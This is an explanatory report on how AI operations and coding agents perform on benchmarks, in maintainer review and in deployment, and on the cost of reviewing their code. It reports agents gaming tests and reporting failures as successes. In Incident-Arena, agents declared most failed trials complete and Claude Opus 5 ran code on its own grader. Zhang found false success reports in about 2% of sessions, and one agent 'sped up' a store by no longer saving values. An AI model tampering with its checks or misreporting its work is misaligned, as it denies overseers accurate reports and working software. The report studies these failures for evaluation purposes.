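SRE-Marathon gives a third of a point for linking a fault to its alerts, another third for also naming the exact cause, and the last third for repairing it. Keep-agent's score of 41.3 came almost entirely from the first two steps. With Kimi K2.5, it linked 77.5% of faults to their alerts, named the exact cause of 49.1%, and repaired 1.7%. Runbook, a script that uses no model and picks actions from a fixed table, scored 33.5, higher than every method except Keep-agent.

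Most agents acted, usually on the right service, but applied the wrong remedy. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls, made 46 changes with Kimi K2.5, 44 of them to services whose faults it never repaired. As the number of faults increased, agents wrote many more incident reports but made few additional repairs.

The repair rates are low partly because of the schedule. The benchmark removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and each method that repaired any faults had a median repair time of at least 411 seconds (nearly seven minutes). ReAct repaired half the faults when there were only five and each stayed until the end of the run. It repaired 18% with ten faults and 0.6% in the full runs. Tian and colleagues caution that these runs also differed in other ways, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of overlap alone.

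Some agents caused new damage. When a method that planned repairs from retrieved logs and measurements used Kimi K2.5, users had about 50% more failed or slow requests than with no agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same method reduced such requests by about 6%. Each comparison relies on one recorded run without an agent, so small differences may be due to chance, but the 50% increase probably isn't.

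### Stopping too soon and changing too much

Incident-Arena's agents found the right actions quickly, with a median of 3.3 minutes to the first one. They carried out every step of the reference repair in 1,638 trials, but only 59% of those trials passed.

In about half of the cases where an agent completed the repair but still failed the test, it had stopped before the service recovered. Usually, the fault had left damage that removing it didn't clear, such as duplicate records or a backlog of work. In most of the other cases, the agent failed a safety check, often by spoiling its own repair. For example, some agents fixed the limit on database connections and then raised it past the permitted maximum.

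Overlapping faults made it easier for agents to stop too soon. In tasks with more than one fault, agents completed only part of the repair in 595 trials. They declared the work complete in 549 of these, and only 15 passed. One symptom may have disappeared while another fault remained.

Waiting longer doesn't seem to be enough to pass. Agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more. On 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, quick finishers did better than agents that took at least five minutes. Some slow agents may have noticed that something was wrong and kept working, so finishing quickly probably didn't itself help. But agents that changed nothing more after a complete repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that made further changes. Fu and colleagues recommend testing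 the service under load and otherwise leaving the repair alone.

More reasoning helped only slightly. Across eight models, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

### Does separate verification help?

None of the four benchmarks compares the same agent with and without a separate verifier. The closest comparison is in SREGym, where STRATUS and Claude Code both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. STRATUS checks each repair, undoes it if it fails and tries again, while Claude Code is a general coding agent that decides how to test its work.

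| Problems | STRATUS, repaired | Claude Code, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| All 90, no noise | 78.5% | 75.6% |
| All 90, with noise | 61.1% | 76.3% |
| 34 from older benchmarks, no noise | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| 13 of new kinds, no noise | 59.0% | 74.4% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for STRATUS's narrow lead in the tests without noise. The lead came from problems like the ones its designers had tested it on, and it disappeared on new kinds of failure. Under noise, STRATUS often ran out of time. The two agents also differ in their tools and in how they process data, so the comparison can't isolate the value of verification. But it does suggest that a strong model can now do much of its own checking, and that a fixed cycle of checks and retries can hurt an agent's performance when disturbances keep interrupting the cycle.

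SRE-Marathon tests a different division of labour in a cleaner comparison. Keep-agent uses the same model prompt as the method that plans from retrieved data, but it groups most of the alerts with ordinary rules. That raised the score from 23.5 to 41.3 with Kimi K2.5, and from 8.2 to 31.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

A separate verifier also has to be protected from the agent. In an early version of Incident-Arena, the instructions for one task didn't say what the agent had to submit. Claude Opus 5 responded by running its own code on the part of the system that graded it. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a badly built environment, but an operations agent with broad access could likewise change the monitoring used to judge its repairs.

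### How far from unattended use

Fu and colleagues frame their benchmark around the "last nine" of reliability. Engineers count a service's availability in nines. Three nines, or 99.9%, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the study, passed 59% of its trials across all reasoning settings. The paper gives the model's pass rate at its best single setting as 60% in one place and 64% or 65% in others. The chance that the model would pass five attempts in a row on the same task averaged 33%.

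But Astra's results varied widely by task. It passed all 15 trials on each of three tasks and none on four others. A company could sensibly let an agent handle the kinds of incident the agent has repeatedly repaired and leave the rest to people. This works only if the company can tell which kind it is facing during an outage, when the diagnosis may be wrong.

The harm also depends on whether the agent recognises its failures. Suppose a service has two outages a month, and an engineer takes an hour to fix each one. If an agent first spent ten minutes on each outage, fixed 60% of them and called the engineer for the rest, average monthly downtime would fall from 120 minutes to 68. If it instead reported every failure as a success, and nobody noticed and called the engineer for another four hours, downtime would rise to 260 minutes. In Incident-Arena, agents declared their work complete in more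 than 80% of failed trials.

The benchmarks are also too small to confirm high reliability. In Incident-Arena, each model made 60 attempts per reasoning setting, on only 20 tasks. Even if all 60 had passed, the true failure rate could be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. Fu and colleagues cite one comparison with humans, the DBA-Bench benchmark, in which database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of failures and the best automated system 17.9%.

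### What deployed agents may do without approval

Microsoft sells an operations agent called Azure SRE Agent, which has two main modes. In Review mode, it investigates and proposes a repair, and an administrator must approve any change to Azure infrastructure. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards. It also has a read-only mode for monitoring. In every mode, the agent needs no approval to run commands that only read data.

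Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous mode for test systems and routine reports. However, a new incident response plan is set to Autonomous by default, so a team has to change that setting to follow the advice. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails or post messages without approval unless the company adds its own controls.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a similar division between investigation and action. It says its DevOps Agent finds the root cause and writes a plan to fix the problem, confirm the fix and reverse it if necessary. AWS promises that its Ops Agent will run a safety check before each action and check afterwards that the issue is resolved, but gives no error rate for either check.

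The most specific measurements come from Amazon's advertising business. AWS reports that the agent analysed the cause of 86% of tickets across nine teams in April and May 2026. Investigation time fell by 58% and total time to resolution by 33%. If faster investigation explains the whole improvement, investigation previously took a little over half of the total time. These are Amazon's own figures, without a comparison group, and they don't include the share of analyses that were correct. The teams had only begun to experiment with agents that write and release fixes by themselves.

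Other figures are closer to advertising. AWS quotes early customers who reported root-cause accuracy of 94% and resolution times up to 75% lower, but doesn't explain how they measured either. When Microsoft made its agent generally available in March 2026, it said its own services had used the agent to mitigate more than 35,000 incidents and were saving over 20,000 engineering hours a month. A month later, Microsoft described 35,000 incidents "handled autonomously" and 50,000 hours saved over nine months, an average of about 5,600 a month. Both figures for hours saved could be true if use had grown steeply. Microsoft (2026) said that by August the agent had "processed" more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services. An incident can be processed without being repaired, and these totals don't show how many repairs failed later or caused new damage.

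Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for the kinds they consistently approve. This is a sensible way to find the incidents an agent handles well, but a few weeks may produce little evidence. If an engineer approves 20 proposals and all 20 work, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The engineer would also need to check each service again after a restart and under normal traffic before counting the repair as a success.

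## When maintainers reject code that passes its tests

Maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's shared code, may refuse to merge a change that passes every test. Much of the evidence on this comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 projects. The projects' developers had already fixed these issues, so each task has both an automatic grade and a human solution that the project merged.

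The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader then runs two sets of tests on the agent's code. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass after the fix, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes. The grader doesn't check the code's length, readability or adherence to the project's conventions.

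### METR's blind review

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers would accept the code that this grader passes. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests on GitHub and either accepted each one or requested changes. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. Five AI models wrote the pull requests, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

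METR didn't tell the maintainers where a pull request came from, and mixed in 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, though on average they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable. Maintainers evidently disagree about the final details, or change their minds.

METR therefore divides a model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate for the original developers' changes. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, 70 of its changes pass the tests, and maintainers accept 34. Maintainers would have accepted about 68 changes from a model as good as the original developers, so the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test score needs no adjustment, because all the human changes pass the tests. The gap between the test score and the maintainer score is 36 points before the adjustment and 20 after it.

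Across the five models, the gap averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Those two figures imply the following averages:

| | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept | Acceptance after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes | 58% | 23% | 33% |
| Merged human changes | 100% | 68% | 100% |

By this calculation, after the adjustment, maintainers would still refuse about 42% of the AI changes that pass the tests. METR describes this share as roughly half. The adjustment assumes maintainers reject good AI code as often as good human code and never accept bad code. If they wrongly accepted one in ten of the bad changes, they should be refusing 49%.

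The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so one person's strictness may explain part of the difference, but the gap appears in all three projects. The gap stayed about the same when METR lowered the threshold to count any change that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These estimates are less stable than METR's usual ones because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

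### Why the maintainers refused

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes were poor quality, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others solved the issue but broke other code, and some didn't solve the issue.

The mix of failures shifted as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to solve the issue. On many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 passed them and fell short only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved quality, and GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

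Better tests could catch many of the changes that break other code or don't solve the issue, because both faults show up when the program runs. But running more of the existing tests would probably catch only a small part of these changes. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which 7.8% of the patches that SWE-bench Verified counts as correct failed the developers' own tests. The audit covered a different set of patches, but 7.8% is far below the share that METR's maintainers refused. Catching more would require new tests for behaviour that the developers never thought to check.

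Tests are less useful for checking quality. Linters can enforce formatting and ban certain patterns, and a program can limit the size of a change. But it usually takes a reader to judge whether a function duplicates an existing one or will confuse the next programmer.

### What the study leaves open

The agents had one attempt at each task, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments. The maintainers had no CI, so they couldn't run the tests or a linter, although METR told them the changes had passed tests. In a normal project, a linter would have reported some of the style problems before anyone read the code, and the agent could have fixed them. METR doesn't regard the result as a limit on the models' abilities and thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

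Some of the bias favours the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' changes and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, though many projects would require them. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of the projects.

The models tested are now old. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports the view of Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, that even two- to tenfold gaps close fast when capabilities double every three to six months. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of 8 minutes would reach 50 minutes in about nine and a half months. That holds only if acceptable code improves as quickly as code that passes tests. METR found that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR counted only models that were the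 best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The closest later test uses written criteria instead of live reviewers. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing criteria for accepting or rejecting a change. Programs and language models then apply the criteria. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and other changes earn marks for quality. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

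These figures aren't comparable with METR's, because Lu and colleagues chose difficult tasks and their scores deduct marks for minor faults. The share of changes without a blocking fault was therefore at least as high as the score. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent. They claim an 81% improvement in grading accuracy, but the figure refers to false accepts in one place and to all grading errors in another. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, so the June scores are no longer the latest.

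One FrontierCode task shows why passing tests isn't enough. A C++ project was supposed to send all its warnings through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a programmer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocking criterion, which seems strict for a fault that does no harm yet, and some of METR's maintainers might have accepted the code.

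### Tests that reject correct code

Benchmark tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI picked ones that o3 often failed, where tests that reject correct code are most likely to turn up.

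In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task, from the Python code checker pylint, is to produce diagrams that use type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of data a variable holds. The original developers had added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The name does not appear in the issue, so a solution that calls its function something else fails before the tests check what it does.

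In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems in one function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the problem described but failed the tests.

A model can still pass such tests if it has seen the answer. The projects are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model linked that parameter to a particular version of Django. A higher score can therefore mean that a model has memorized more of the benchmark.

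OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then audited in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), while a review by engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

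The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, at least 7 to 14 percentage points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some of these have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%, so the agents may be worse at noticing what a test leaves out.

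False rejects also affect METR's comparison, because METR assumed maintainers would refuse every change that failed the tests. In a side check, the maintainers accepted such a change for one of 27 issues. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%, which would cut the adjusted gap from 24 points to about 12. METR's other result, that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the changes that pass, doesn't depend on this assumption.

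### Satisfying the test without doing the task

An agent can also pass its checks without serving their purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen without intent to deceive, because an agent that keeps revising its work until a check passes may come across a change that satisfies the check without fixing the problem.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2%. This category includes false reports of any kind, not just gamed tests. At that rate, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day would have about 20 such reports daily. The problem may be shrinking. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on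 complex tasks.

The usual defence is to write-protect the tests or run hidden ones. FrontierCode adds its tests to the project only after the agent has finished, and limits which files a change may touch. But an agent can't learn from hidden tests that a function must be called `get_annotation`, so hidden tests are fair only if they check what the task states. To address this, FrontierCode has a language model adapt the tests to the names in each solution. This should reduce false rejects, but it could cause a false accept if the model adapts a test too generously.

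Tests that the agent writes also need to be checked. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% had a weak check of the result or no explicit one. Such a test can detect a crash because it runs the code, but it may miss a wrong answer. FrontierCode runs the agent's tests on the original, faulty code and requires them to fail, as the executor did with the shop's test for 41 orders.

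Many projects apparently don't require proof that a performance change works before merging it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged changes that agents had written to make programs faster or leaner. Of 30 such changes, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine had no significant effect or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that anything had improved.

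### The argument that only deployment can settle it

Krentsel and colleagues argue that no check before release can guarantee acceptable software. They start from the loop in which an agent revises a program P until an evaluator E accepts it. The evaluator compares P with written requirements R, using a model M of the environment. (M is a set of assumptions about users, machines and failures, not a language model.) The loop ends when

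E(P, R, M) = pass

What people care about is whether P satisfies their intent I in the real world W. Krentsel and colleagues describe three ways in which a program can pass and still disappoint them:

| Gap | What goes wrong | Can anyone prove it closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation gap | E passes a program that breaks R under M | Yes, in principle |
| Requirement gap | R leaves out or distorts part of I | Not in general |
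| Model gap | M leaves out or distorts part of W | Not in general |

The main example is an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made the store six times faster, and it passed every correctness test, but it no longer saved the values. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated them whenever a test requested them. Nobody had specified that the store must keep whatever users give it, which was a requirement gap. The predictable test values were a model gap, because real values follow no such pattern.

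A formal proof can close the evaluation gap by showing that P meets R in every situation that M allows. Krentsel and colleagues give several reasons why the requirement gap is hard to close with a proof. People can often judge an example more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgment, and they discover some of what they want only by using the product. A program trained to imitate their past judgments could match all of them and still misjudge the next case.

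The model gap is hard to rule out by proof because nothing inside M can show what M has left out. A more detailed model has the same problem, and the world keeps changing. Testing in the real world avoids the problem for the conditions that happen to occur, but many others, such as a large outage, are too rare or dangerous to try out. Proof is possible only in narrow cases, such as a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers. It has a fixed list of possible inputs and one right answer for each, so we can prove whether it adds correctly, but not whether it will overheat.

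Adding reviewers doesn't help with these two gaps if they all read the same requirements and trust the same tests. Krentsel and colleagues propose a second loop around the first. Engineers release the software to a few users, monitor it and keep a way to reverse the change. If someone rejects the software's behavior, the engineers work out whether P, R, M or E was at fault, correct it and run the first loop again. Spotify already does part of this when it migrates its least critical components first.

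Data on merged code fits the claim that changes approved before release can still need fixing later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 agent pull requests after they were merged and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of agent changes would. At merge time, the changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the rest. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes.

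METR's quality rejections also fit, since many project conventions are requirements that nobody wrote into the issue. But several of the other failures were evaluation gaps, which better checking can close before release. For example, a maintainer who timed the old and new versions of a program would have found many of the speed changes that made no difference. Krentsel and colleagues show that some faults will always escape, but they don't measure how many, which a team needs to know when deciding whether to write more tests.

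Their definitions also cover only false accepts. The pylint tests rejected correct code because they enforced a requirement that the issue didn't state and nobody intended. Deployment won't reveal such errors, because the rejected code is never deployed.

The argument also relies on human judgment as the final standard, and that standard is inconsistent. In METR's baseline, maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged. A single maintainer's rejection of an agent's change is therefore fairly weak evidence that the change is bad, and a second opinion may be more useful than another round of revision.

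Krentsel and colleagues would let lightweight automatic checks handle routine changes and reserve realistic trials and human attention for changes that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse. They expect human judgment to become the scarcest resource, because money can buy more computing power and better models, but not more time from the few people with the authority to decide what the software should do.

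## When reviewing the code costs more than it saves

Krentsel and colleagues expect human judgment to become scarce, and at least one company has already run short of it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target, but its reviewers couldn't keep up.

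### How output doubled

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The monthly number barely changed when the email went out, and it took ten months to double.

To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI tools. They then subtracted the change in output among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months, including 113 who never adopted the tools. If pressure from the target led everyone to open 10% more pull requests, for example, that increase would cancel out.

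By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 46% above its old level with continued use. The rest of the doubling occurred among users and non-users alike, so it's unclear whether AI caused it. The average gain over all the months after adoption was 22% by this method. It was 14% to 18% by two stricter methods, but those results could be due to chance. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but developers chose how much to use AI, and productive developers may use it more.

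The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that engineers didn't meet the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Conditions were unusually good because the company set no limit on AI spending and had many new repositories. Adopting AI raised output by only 12% in repositories created before 2022, compared with 44% in newer ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance.

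### What happened to review

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. That doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI and by reading less:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
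| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. If the earlier shares still applied in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and the number without a written human comment quadrupled. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully before approving it without a comment, but it's impossible to tell from the records which ones did.

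Reviews also took longer to finish. After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final decision than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came more from busy reviewers than from extra repairs. The slowest tenth of merged changes with a written human comment once took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged changes, the threshold peaked near 66 hours, then fell because more of them bypassed careful review.

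*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories from AI developers and found that reviewers had come to write fewer comments per thousand lines of code. The rate fell for changes with and without detected AI use, so reviewers seem to be giving all code less attention.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. In the survey, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, while 22% said it had become easier. About a third said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Only 9% of the people invited to the survey responded, and overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to respond.

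Authors used to do some of this extra work. In the survey, 49% of respondents said authors were now less able to explain their own changes, and 26% said the opposite. When an author submits code without understanding it, the reviewer has to be the first person to work out what it does.

### Whether reverts measure quality

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly even as human review decreased. He and colleagues did not trace each revert to the change it undid, so this figure is not the share of AI-written changes that the company later reverted.

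The share of pull requests that are reverts can also fall while the number of reverts rises. If 20 of 1,000 pull requests are reverts one month and 36 of 2,000 a year later, the share drops from 2% to 1.8%, but the company has had to undo 16 more changes. Similarly, at the usage levels of April 2026, adopting AI raised reverts per developer to about 1.4 times their old level, and all pull requests to 1.8 times.

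A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and finds it easier to undo that change than to repair it. A duplicated function or a confusing design rarely meets all three conditions, but maintainers in METR's blind review rejected many changes for such faults.

Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their previous level, a larger increase than for reverts. Developers may have been clearing old bugs or repairing new ones. To find out, He et al. checked what developers did in the week after merging an AI-written change. The developers opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. They were busier in general, with no clear excess of bug fixes. This check misses bugs that a colleague fixed or that surfaced after the first week.

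The evidence rules out a sudden collapse in quality at this company, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. Data from other companies look worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes Faros AI's records of 22,000 developers, in which bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output. The figures come from a vendor of tools for measuring engineering teams and have no randomised comparison group, but incidents measure harm more directly than reverts do.

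### A break-even rule

Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand. With an agent, someone spends s minutes specifying the task and someone spends r minutes reviewing the result. The reviewer accepts a share a of the results, and a person redoes the rest by hand. The agent saves time on average only if

s + r + (1-a)H < H

which simplifies to

s + r < aH

If a task takes a person an hour and half of the agent's results are accepted, delegating the task saves an average of 30 minutes before counting the time spent specifying it and reviewing the result. If specifying takes 5 minutes, a 15-minute review leaves a net saving of 10 minutes per task, and a 30-minute review leaves a net loss of 5 minutes.

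The loss can be hard for the author to see because it falls on the reviewer. With the 30-minute review, the author saves 25 minutes, even after spending 5 on instructions and an average of 30 on redoing rejected work. The reviewer spends 30 minutes, so together they lose 5.

Sending rejected work back to the agent doesn't change the break-even point if each round takes the same time and has the same chance of acceptance. The average time becomes (s + r)/a, which is below H under the same condition as before. But gains and losses both grow. In the example, the 15-minute review now saves 20 minutes per task, and the 30-minute review adds 10.

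Missed errors add another cost. Let q be the share of accepted changes with a fault that hand-written code would not have had, and D the average time it takes to deal with one. The condition becomes

s + r + aqD < aH

If one accepted change in 20 has such a fault, and each fault takes eight hours to sort out, this adds an average of 12 minutes per task. With a 15-minute review, the net result is then a loss of 2 minutes per task instead of a saving of 10. Cutting the review to 5 minutes would save 10 minutes of reviewing, but if that doubled the number of missed faults, the net loss would grow to 4 minutes.

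The price of the AI matters less than the cost of reviewing its code. By April 2026, the company in He and colleagues' study was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. At $150 an hour, $19 covers less than eight minutes of a developer's time.

### METR's trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of the 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

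The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning them up. The average task took two hours, so at a 44% acceptance rate the break-even rule would allow 53 minutes for instructions and review. This comparison is loose because developers often asked for pieces smaller than a whole task. The trial counted the code author's time, including changes made after review, but not the reviewer's. If AI-assisted code took the reviewer longer to read, the total loss was larger than 19%.

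The result comes from models that are long out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 57 developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. The sample had also become skewed, because many developers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

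Developers' beliefs in the first trial did not match the measurements. This still matters because most evidence on ways to lighten review comes from asking developers what helps.

### How fixed hours cap merges

If reviewers have T hours a week and each review takes r hours, they can complete T/r reviews, and the team can merge at most

aT/r

changes, however many the agents write. Ten reviewers who each spend eight hours a week on review, about the median in Newman and colleagues' survey, have 80 hours. At half an hour per review and a 50% acceptance rate, they can merge 80 changes a week. If the agents write 160, the reviewers just keep up. If the agents write 1,000, the team still merges 80 and the queue grows by 840.

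To merge more, the team has to add reviewing hours, review faster, raise the acceptance rate, or let some changes through without human review. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of reviewers grew by half, more approvals came without comment, and nearly a third of changes went through without any human review. The acceptance rate fell, from 91% of pull requests merged to 85%. Capacity for careful review barely changed, with the median reviewer completing about three commented reviews a month.

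### From code written to software released

A merged change still has to become a product that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of when they adopted AI tools. It matches each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

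| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, the usual measure of coding activity, rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and launching applications. In their model, each stage combines the output X of the stage before with human effort L. With equal weights, which are chosen here for illustration, the output of a stage is

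Y = (½X^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The estimates imply that ρ is -3, so the inputs are poor substitutes. If X and L both start at 1 and only X rises, to 2.8, Y rises by just 24%. Even unlimited code would raise Y by only 26% unless people also did more.

The model fits the pattern, but that doesn't show review is the main obstacle. The largest drop in the table comes before review, between lines of code and pull requests. Each pull request contained roughly seven times as many lines as before, some of which may be padding. Longer pull requests take more effort to review, so padding and review effort are overlapping explanations.

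Releases can also lag for reasons unrelated to review. A team that releases monthly will still publish twelve versions a year, even if each contains twice as many changes. People also have to decide what is worth building, and an agent that writes code faster doesn't speed up that decision. The data leave out most software that companies build for internal use, where a merged change may reach users without a formal release.

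A lack of customers may also limit the benefit of faster review, which would not help a product that nobody wants or can find. Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple and Google app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new applications rose in most of them, but their total use in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any. A growing share of new applications found almost no audience.

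### Do AI reviewers help?

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on a pull request before or alongside human review. They compared 689 maintainers who began working with it with 1,902 who did not. The maintainers who worked with it then handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each, or roughly a quarter more comments in total.

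With AI review, pull requests from people merged slightly faster and those from automated accounts merged more slowly. Most of these accounts follow fixed rules for tasks such as updating libraries, so the result is weak evidence about coding agents. Submissions from people jumped in the first month and later fell below those in the comparison group, while automated submissions kept rising. Quick feedback may encourage people to submit more, which would use up some of the time that AI review saves. But maintainers may also have turned the tool on because they expected more work.

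In the survey, developers who used AI to review were no better at keeping up than those who didn't, and reported slightly more difficulty. Newman and colleagues think overload leads people to adopt AI review, which would hide any benefit. Most respondents said AI improved the quality and speed of their reviews, but 54% said it missed important problems at least half the time, and 46% worried that often that they had relied on it too much.

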